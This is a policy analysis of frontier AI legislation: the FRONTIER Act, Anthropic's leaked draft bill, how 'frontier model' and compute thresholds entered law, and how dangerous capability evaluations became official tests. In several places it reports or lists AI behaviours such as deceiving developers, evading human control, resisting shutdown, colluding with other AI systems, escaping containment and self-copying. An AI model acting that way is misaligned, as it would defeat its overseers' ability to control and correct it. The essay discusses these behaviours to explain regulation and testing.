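Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have gone furthest in writing federal rules for frontier AI. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but said its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

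The sponsors then took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places stricter duties on larger companies. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it did so. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

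Those very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge both whether the company's safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows its own policy. The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, check their independence and approve their methods. An IVO could lose its license if a model it verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

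This part of the bill apparently owes more to a nonprofit than to a lab. The nonprofit, Fathom, says it developed and championed the independent verification model and takes no donations from frontier labs or other corporations. This is Fathom's own account, but it makes Fathom at least a plausible alternative to the labs as the source of the bill's central institution.

The bill defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale in return for a useful product. The definition also gives a developer a reason to forecast very large benefits,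 and the IVO would have to decide how much of the forecast to accept.

The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model without first going to court. The procedure runs on a tight schedule:

1. The Secretary decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.
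3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asks for a hearing on the last day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding.
5. The developer can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court says otherwise, and the court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

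A lab could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before any judge considered whether the Secretary was right, unless it had a constitutional claim. In return, the bill protects labs by barring all other federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

The orders cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters after the Hugging Face breach. The bill would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. But to halt the model, the Secretary would have had to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

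The Under Secretary must review the rules for safety frameworks every year, but can only raise the compute and revenue thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

Some of the bill's wording comes from California's S.B. 53, much of which the bill would override. The bill's list of incidents that developers must report includes a model deceiving its own developer "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", which is almost word for word from the California law.

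### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text marked "Privileged & Confidential" and dated 29 September. The findings section and some penalties are blank. The draft doesn't name Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who had written it, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, removed the doubt by publicly defending it.

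It grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company published in June, eight days after the OpenAI proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed. Anthropic proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving fast and largely without the company.

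| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses evaluators? | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Nobody. Evaluators certify themselves. |
| Who can block a model, and how? | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order for up to 45 days, then a renewable one for 90. A court can review the final order afterwards. | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce persuades it. The first suspension lasts 45 days. |
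| Who can update the standards? | The Under Secretary, who reviews the framework rules every year and also sets rules for evaluators | Only Congress. Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. |
| Which state laws does it preempt? | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Similar subjects, plus state action to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
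| Which state laws survive? | Laws on children, consumer protection, privacy and the use of AI, and general laws not aimed at AI developers | Laws on children, consumer protection, privacy and the use of AI, along with whistleblower laws and common-law liability |

The two texts share some odd details. Both use a 45-day suspension, send disputes to one court in Washington, and have outside evaluators report about every six months (180 days in Anthropic's draft). The FRONTIER Act was public more than two months before the date on Anthropic's text, so the lab probably borrowed these details from the legislators, though both may have drawn on an earlier document. The important change is that Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge, while the FRONTIER Act gives it to the Secretary.

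Preemption would last indefinitely under the FRONTIER Act as well. Its sponsors dropped the three-year limit from their June draft, but they confined preemption to three listed subjects. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's aims for the bill, which include giving developers "clear rules of the road". A company that objected to conflicting state laws would have reason to like either text.

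### What the critics said

The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) made the fullest comparison in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Bullock warned that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a very large developer still chooses its own licensed evaluator, or IVO, and could shop around. The bill also makes IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But an IVO could lose its license, which is probably a stronger incentive to audit carefully than anything in Anthropic's draft.

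The harshest objections concerned the process for blocking a model. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill had made him "viscerally angry".

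A judge could presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be the whole reason for the case. But when a statute lists the disadvantages of acting but not those of waiting, a developer's lawyers will use the omission. The state provision makes this worse because it closes an alternative route. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still try to have a model suspended.

Hashim's last major objection was that only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time." This objection is hard for Anthropic to answer because it expects its own technology to change so quickly. Its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be fully improving itself within a year. To keep up, the draft would rely on Congress to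 pass a second frontier AI law promptly, when it has not yet passed its first.

Hashim did think Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security and on two dangers the Act handles less well: a model escaping containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act and S.B. 53, though the draft combines this with a $500 million revenue test. The text seems better in these places because a lab has technical knowledge that congressional staff would be less likely to have, such as what a containment failure looks like from the inside.

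### Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Cimino's response and objects to nearly every part of it. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the June framework could look like as a bill, so Anthropic wrote one and gave it to a few congressional offices already working on the subject. The bill did not include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

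He agreed that the preemption wording needed work and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model. This would partly answer Bullock, because a state could then set the standards that the draft does not let Commerce set. It would also bring back some of the patchwork of state rules that preemption is supposed to prevent. Cimino added that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation, so a proposal had to address their concerns too.

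He defended the basic design of the blocking power. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but "the bar can't be so high that the power ...". He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals.

Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because an AI disaster might be impossible to undo. He noted that even the workplace law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He wrote that the government's handling of Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown it could already do this in practice, but in an ad hoc way that had damaged relations with allies.

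Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. It was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk when it published the June framework, and Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. But the FRONTIER Act addresses the same fear with written findings, deadlines, notice to Congress and a ban on blocking models by other means. Anthropic could have let Commerce act first and asked for stricter versions of those safeguards, or for a judge to review an order within days.

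Cimino's defense of the draft's threshold for catastrophic harm was stronger. He said Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to revisit it. The FRONTIER Act also uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the objection that they are too high applies to both bills.

Mowshowitz also objected to the draft as a starting point for negotiation. Offices that receive finished text from a lab may treat it as a template, and later compromises start from there. If the company best known for asking for regulation will accept less than an existing bipartisan bill, its competitors have little reason to offer more.

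Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the text within days of the leak. Cimino suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November, Amodei published a second part to the September essay. Its proposed speed limits on self-improving AI went further than the draft, but they were principles for a law, which are much easier to agree with than specific clauses.

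## How "frontier model" became a legal category

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill give different people the power to stop a model, but both target companies that train "frontier models". California, New York and Illinois already use the phrase in law. The phrase had no settled meaning at the start of 2023. A group of researchers proposed a definition that July but warned that it wasn't precise enough to use in regulation.

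The phrase "frontier model" is easier to trace than most ideas in this field because its definitions are short and have known dates, and some of their wording is unusual enough to recognize in later documents.

### An ordinary adjective

About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a summit participant and advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. "The term 'Frontier AI' was coined by Open AI," he wrote. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich looked for earlier uses of the term and reported her findings in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

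"Frontier technology" goes back at least to a 1955 magazine article about guided missiles. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the country's science minister wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and a month later CIO Magazine described deep learning as "frontier AI research". The first academic article Nerlich found with the phrase, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about medicine. In these early AI examples, "frontier" just means cutting-edge and doesn't suggest danger or separate one class of models from another.

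So Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the phrase. He would have had better evidence for saying that people at OpenAI helped turn it into a category for regulators.

### Five definitions in six months

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed testing "frontier models" for dangerous capabilities, defining them as models near the limit of current ability that also differed from earlier ones. On 6 July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models by their danger instead, and OpenAI put the paper on its website. Later that month, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced a third definition.

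Britain then used two more definitions of "frontier". The government gave the first in September, when it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. A few weeks later, it defined the word differently in its papers for the summit.

| Date (2023) | Who | What makes a model "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | It is close to or above the average ability of the most capable models, and differs from others in scale, design or mix of capabilities |
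| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | It is highly capable and "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | It would "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| September | UK Taskforce | It is highly capable, and its dangerous abilities could be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
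| October–November | Bletchley papers | It can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The Taskforce's definition comes from a post about the paper that Anderljung and two other researchers, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, had published on GovAI's website on 10 July. They slightly reworded the paper's definition, and the government copied the new wording, including the phrase "sufficient to severely threaten". None of the three worked for a lab, although some of their co-authors on the paper did.

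By the time of the summit, the main definition no longer mentioned danger. Its new wording most closely matches the Frontier Model Forum's. Both texts compare a model with "the capabilities present" in the most advanced ones (the Forum adds "currently"), and both require that it can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Forum's text came first, and officials were in regular contact with the Forum's members that autumn. The drafters probably started from the industry's version, though they could have arrived at the wording independently, since there are only so many ways to describe the best models.

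Read literally, the Frontier Model Forum's definition excludes every model already on the market, since the most advanced existing model can't exceed itself. The Bletchley Declaration fixed this by covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. It also partly restored danger as a criterion by including narrow AI systems that could cause harm.

A few months later, the EU used nearly the same formula in the AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The EU had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, so its drafters could easily have taken the wording from there without looking at anything the Forum wrote.

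As models improve, the two meanings stop describing the same models. Suppose that in a few years a mid-range model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, while the best models are far more capable. The mid-range model would be dangerous but nowhere near the most advanced. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post, pointed out this problem with the July paper's definition and also gave advice on the politics of the word. According to the post, "frontier" was well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who associated it with discovery and John F. Kennedy. But the industry seemed to have settled on the word, so anyone who used it might appear more sympathetic to the companies than they were.

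### Who wrote the July paper

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, a research group at Cohere. A ninth, at Harvard, worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The six authors listed first all helped set the paper's direction, and three of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

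That is a lot of company involvement in a proposal for regulating those companies, but the contents are not what a lobbyist would have ordered. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and they considered licensing both the release and the development of frontier models. They also raised the risk of regulatory capture themselves. Rules that relied on the industry's expertise could end up favoring the industry, so they wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone put their ideas into practice. (A note on the first page warns that not every author endorsed every claim, and that their employers hadn't endorsed any.)

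The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition is weak. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous enough to regulate, but a developer needs to know whether the rules apply before training starts, and nobody could reliably predict what a model would be able to do. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which would at least avoid having to prove danger first.

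The word "could" was also important to the definition. "Frontier AI Regulation" didn't consider any broadly capable model to have met its definition yet, so the category may have been empty in July 2023. The paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might qualify.

### How danger became a number

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues offered a way to make the term precise. A regulator could treat any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) as potentially dangerous if its training used more than a set number of calculations, such as 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

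A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and an outsider can check it. Training at the threshold would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone, by the estimates the paper used, so any developer above it could probably afford to comply. The paper still did not offer "a definite recommendation", and it suggested that the threshold could fall over time as algorithms improved.

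President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than four months later. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined in two ways. The first definition required training on broad data, "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or the potential to be easily modified to perform strongly at them. A model could meet this definition even if its developer added safeguards. The second definition applied to reporting duties until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if most of the training data were biological sequences.

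The figure appeared in print before the order, but that alone is modest evidence of borrowing, because anybody looking for a round number just above the existing models might have picked 10^26. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from LawAI, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

The examples of danger are much better evidence. Anderljung and colleagues listed four, and three of them turn up in the order, in the same sequence:

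| July paper | Executive order |
|---|---|
| "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Making it substantially easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | Not included |
| "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "Enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" |
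| "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "The evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Two groups worried about AI would both think of weapons and hacking, but they would be unlikely to independently choose a phrase as clumsy as "through means of deception and obfuscation". Either the order's drafters were working from the paper or both groups were copying something older. The shared phrase also makes the number look less like a coincidence.

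This is probably the clearest textual link between researchers at labs and American policy on frontier models. It can't be traced to any one company, because the paper had two dozen authors and readers can't tell who wrote the list or suggested the figure. The order's drafters also changed the list, dropping disinformation and adding nuclear and radiological weapons.

By the time President Trump revoked the order, state legislators had borrowed from it.

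### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

California's S.B. 1047 shows how much one word in a definition can matter. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The second test was meant to catch efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the second test with a cost test and changed the "or" to "and", so a model had to use more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million to train.

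At first this made no practical difference, because training on that scale cost more than $100 million anyway. But computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 to be covered. The earlier version would have caught more models over time, and the final one would have caught fewer. A state agency could have adjusted the computing figure from 2027 but not the dollar figure. (The $100 million also matches the estimate in the July 2023 paper, though that proves little about such a round number.)

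S.B. 53, the successor to the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, left out the cost test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) uses S.B. 53's definitions almost word for word. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

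The states took both the number and the wording of this clause, down to the words "integer or", from the stopgap definition in Biden's order. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, Aspen Digital, 2026) traces the rest of the definition, the foundation model clause, to a Stanford paper that introduced that term, with a revision probably influenced by the EU's debates. The labs' most visible contribution to the state definition is therefore the word "frontier".

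Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California and of New York's RAISE Act, which New York had amended along the same lines. All three states set the compute threshold at 10^26 training operations.

California and Illinois count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Biden's order did not clearly count these later stages. Developers now use a good deal of their computing in them, so a definition limited to the first run would miss much of it.

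### The EU's two lines

The EU has a wider category, general-purpose AI models, with a smaller one inside it. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission gave a rough test in guidelines published in July 2025: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that figure can still fall outside the category if it only does a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or composing music.

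Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer then has extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, taking into account its size, training data, test results and number of users. The reporting duties in Biden's executive order covered a general-purpose model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

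The two European figures are easy to confuse. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), in a comparison with Illinois, gives the European threshold for regulating general-purpose models as 10^25, a hundred times too high.

| Text | Name of the category | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dual-use foundation model | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | A separate definition based on dangerous tasks |
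| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 | Commission can designate others |
| S.B. 1047, final version (vetoed) | Covered model | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million. Separate test for fine-tuned models. |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier model | 10^26 | Heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier model | 10^26 | Duties rise with revenue and AI spending |
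| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier model | 10^25 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Covered frontier model | None | Classified test of cyber capabilities |

The last row again defines frontier models by danger. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that officials had 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS that he was concerned about how vague the selection was.

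A secret test is harder for labs to game than a public number, but it also makes it harder for them to know whether they have passed. Outsiders can't check whether the agency treats companies equally. These problems would be serious in a law with penalties, but they matter less while the scheme is voluntary.

### A worked example

There is a standard estimate for the computing needed to train a language model:

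training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations is above the EU's threshold, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. It isn't a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, where the threshold is 10^26. Anthropic's draft would count it as one if its developer had enough revenue.

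To reach 10^26 operations with the same amount of data, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. With the same number of parameters, it would need about 42 trillion tokens. Or it could keep both the same and use another 6.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. California and Illinois would then treat the model as a frontier model because they count later training.

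A model's design also affects its compute count. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those. If the model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. It might be less capable than a model that used every parameter, but it could be much more than a tenth as capable.

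The same formula helps explain the EU's lower figure. The Commission says 10^23 is typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data. A model that size would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

### Why have a separate category?

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary product rules wouldn't be enough for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Once a model is widely used, it is hard to stop people from misusing it. A model can also spread quickly if someone steals it or its developer gives it away, and then nobody can recall it.

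Together, these are a good argument for acting before release but a weaker one for any particular boundary, since a model trained with just under 10^26 operations can also surprise its developers. The practical argument for a boundary is that regulators have limited staff and most AI developers have no chance of building something catastrophic. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear exemption for small companies and universities. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, likewise aimed it at "a small number of well-resourced companies".

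Lawmakers could have picked out those companies by name, revenue or spending on computing. The big advantage of counting operations over testing directly for danger is that everyone gets the same answer.

### A proxy for a proxy

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that compute doesn't matter in itself. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, LawAI describes it as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Each step adds error, and developers have a reason to exploit that error once the threshold determines which of them are regulated.

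The error also grows with time. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^26 model from 2023 with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. If the older model was risky enough to regulate, so is the newer one, but only the EU's threshold would cover it. The abandoned "or" in S.B. 1047 was meant to cover such models.

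Lenhart and colleagues point out other ways around the states' definition. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and the small model may stay below the threshold while keeping much of the large one's ability. A developer can also have several small models work together. The definition may not count the computing a model uses to reason after release, which can make the same model much more capable.

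A fixed threshold also ends up covering too many models. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models had passed 10^26, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 won't be near the frontier in the ordinary sense. By then "frontier model" will just mean a large model, which isn't what the July paper or the Forum meant by it.

The obvious remedy is to update the number, but governments have a poor record of doing so. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

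Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures, but they are still slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier's *Defining "Frontier AI"* cites estimates of six months to more than four years for a federal agency to issue a rule. Companies can also challenge new definitions in court. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in a federal law included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower weren't small. They lost in 2011 because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024. A lab that challenged an agency's definition of "frontier model" would now have a better chance of winning, unless Congress had clearly told the agency to define the term.

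The EU has the most flexibility because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model individually. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, which is a weak safeguard when the threshold may be out of date within a year or two.

### Small and open developers

Critics also worry that compute thresholds are unfair to small companies and to those that release their models openly. The complaint about small companies is hard to sustain against the state laws at present, because a company that can spend $100 million on a training run isn't small in the usual sense, and one with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties. Training a model at the EU's threshold would probably cost around $10 million at the same 2023 prices, which a well-funded startup could manage, and the cost keeps falling.

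The revenue test also has a gap. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue, so it could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

Openly released models are a harder problem. Anderljung and colleagues saw that a developer could release a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it past that point. They suggested some minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. The states instead add later training to the original total. This deals with the loophole, but it makes it less clear whether a startup has trained a frontier model if it makes small changes to somebody else's model that already used more than 10^26 operations. The definition of a "frontier developer" refers to a person who trains one using the specified amount of computing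 power, which suggests that the startup wouldn't qualify because it used very little, but the definition doesn't explicitly settle the point. S.B. 1047 was clearer, because a fine-tuned model counted separately only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

In Europe, developers of open general-purpose models face lighter reporting requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. That exception seems reasonable given the July paper's third concern, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

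### What the category leaves out

Stilgoe's larger complaint in 2023 was that governments were paying attention to the wrong things. He thought the dangers on the Bletchley agenda were "mostly imaginary" and wanted governments to talk about people's actual hopes and fears. "Imaginary" is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, but his point about attention still applies. An employer can discriminate with a model trained on a millionth of the threshold compute, and a police force can make a wrongful arrest with face-recognition software that isn't a general-purpose model.

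Rights and labor groups made the same criticism of Biden's order, according to Lenhart and colleagues. The order's most concrete category concerned national security, while weaker parts of the policy dealt with surveillance, discrimination and working conditions. Supporters can reply that a definition written for catastrophes isn't supposed to cover everything, and Anderljung and colleagues said that frontier rules should be only one part of a broader set. The EU has adopted both frontier rules and broader ones, which regulate high-risk uses of AI whatever the size of the model. Congress has passed neither kind of law, so critics have reason to fear that passing a frontier bill would leave it with little interest in regulating AI further.

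Some legislators concede that the category may turn out to be too narrow even to cover catastrophic risks. The sponsors of a separate Illinois bill wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

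## How "dangerous capability evaluations" became official tests

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to determine whether any of them is dangerous. For that, governments have largely adopted a method the labs were already using, the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm, such as breaking into a power company's network. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Researchers proposed the two as a pair in 2023. Capability tests have since become government policy in Britain, the United States and the EU, while alignment tests have a clear place only in the EU's code, where part of their role is optional.

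### The 2023 plan

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out both kinds of test and a plan for acting on the results. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at frontier labs: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The paper defined "extreme" as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption, such as a war between states. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophe is far lower.

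Locksmiths can break into most houses, but most of them don't want to, and that protects the houses. Capability tests measure a model's skill, while alignment tests measure its inclinations, such as whether it seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems against people.

Shevlane and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for combining capability and alignment tests. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment tests that the model would behave as intended. A developer that runs only capability tests can learn that its model is dangerous, but not whether the model should be trusted.

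The results were supposed to affect decisions at four points:

1. Before training, the developer tests earlier and smaller models and forecasts what the planned one will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at intervals. A bad enough result should make it pause, then look for the cause, change its methods or settle for a weaker model.
3. Before release, the results go into a risk assessment of whether to release the model at all, and with what guardrails.
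4. After release, the developer watches for surprises, retests the model when an update could add risk, and withdraws it if necessary.

The plan also covered models that a company uses only internally, such as coding assistants for its own researchers.

Three groups would do the testing. Developers would have to test their own models, since nobody else has the same access or knows them as well. Outside researchers would also explore them, probably through a programming interface. Independent auditors would judge whether a model was safe to release, or supply evidence for that judgment. Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to make audits mandatory for highly capable models, and thought that a mature system might require an auditor or regulator to approve a risky training run.

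Some of this was already happening. The Alignment Research Center had run its self-copying test on Anthropic's Claude as well as on GPT-4, and OpenAI and its outside testers had tested GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

The name was also already in use. Jade Leung of OpenAI and two others had organized a workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations" that February, and Sam Altman used nearly the same phrase in the Senate about a week before the paper came out. So an official who picked up the idea in 2023 could have got it from the paper, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 or Altman.

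### Which capabilities governments adopted

The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities. In the table, "required" means every provider covered by the EU code's safety chapter must assess the corresponding risk, and "appendix" means the code lists the capability as a possible source of risk.

| Capability | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | UK institute's first statement (November 2023) | EU code (July 2025) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
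|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Yes | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes | Required | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Yes | Required | No |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | Appendix | No |
| Self-proliferation: escaping, copying itself and paying its own way | Yes | Yes | Appendix | No |
| AI development: building or improving other AI systems | No | Possibly | Appendix | No |
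| Long-horizon planning | No | No | Appendix | No |
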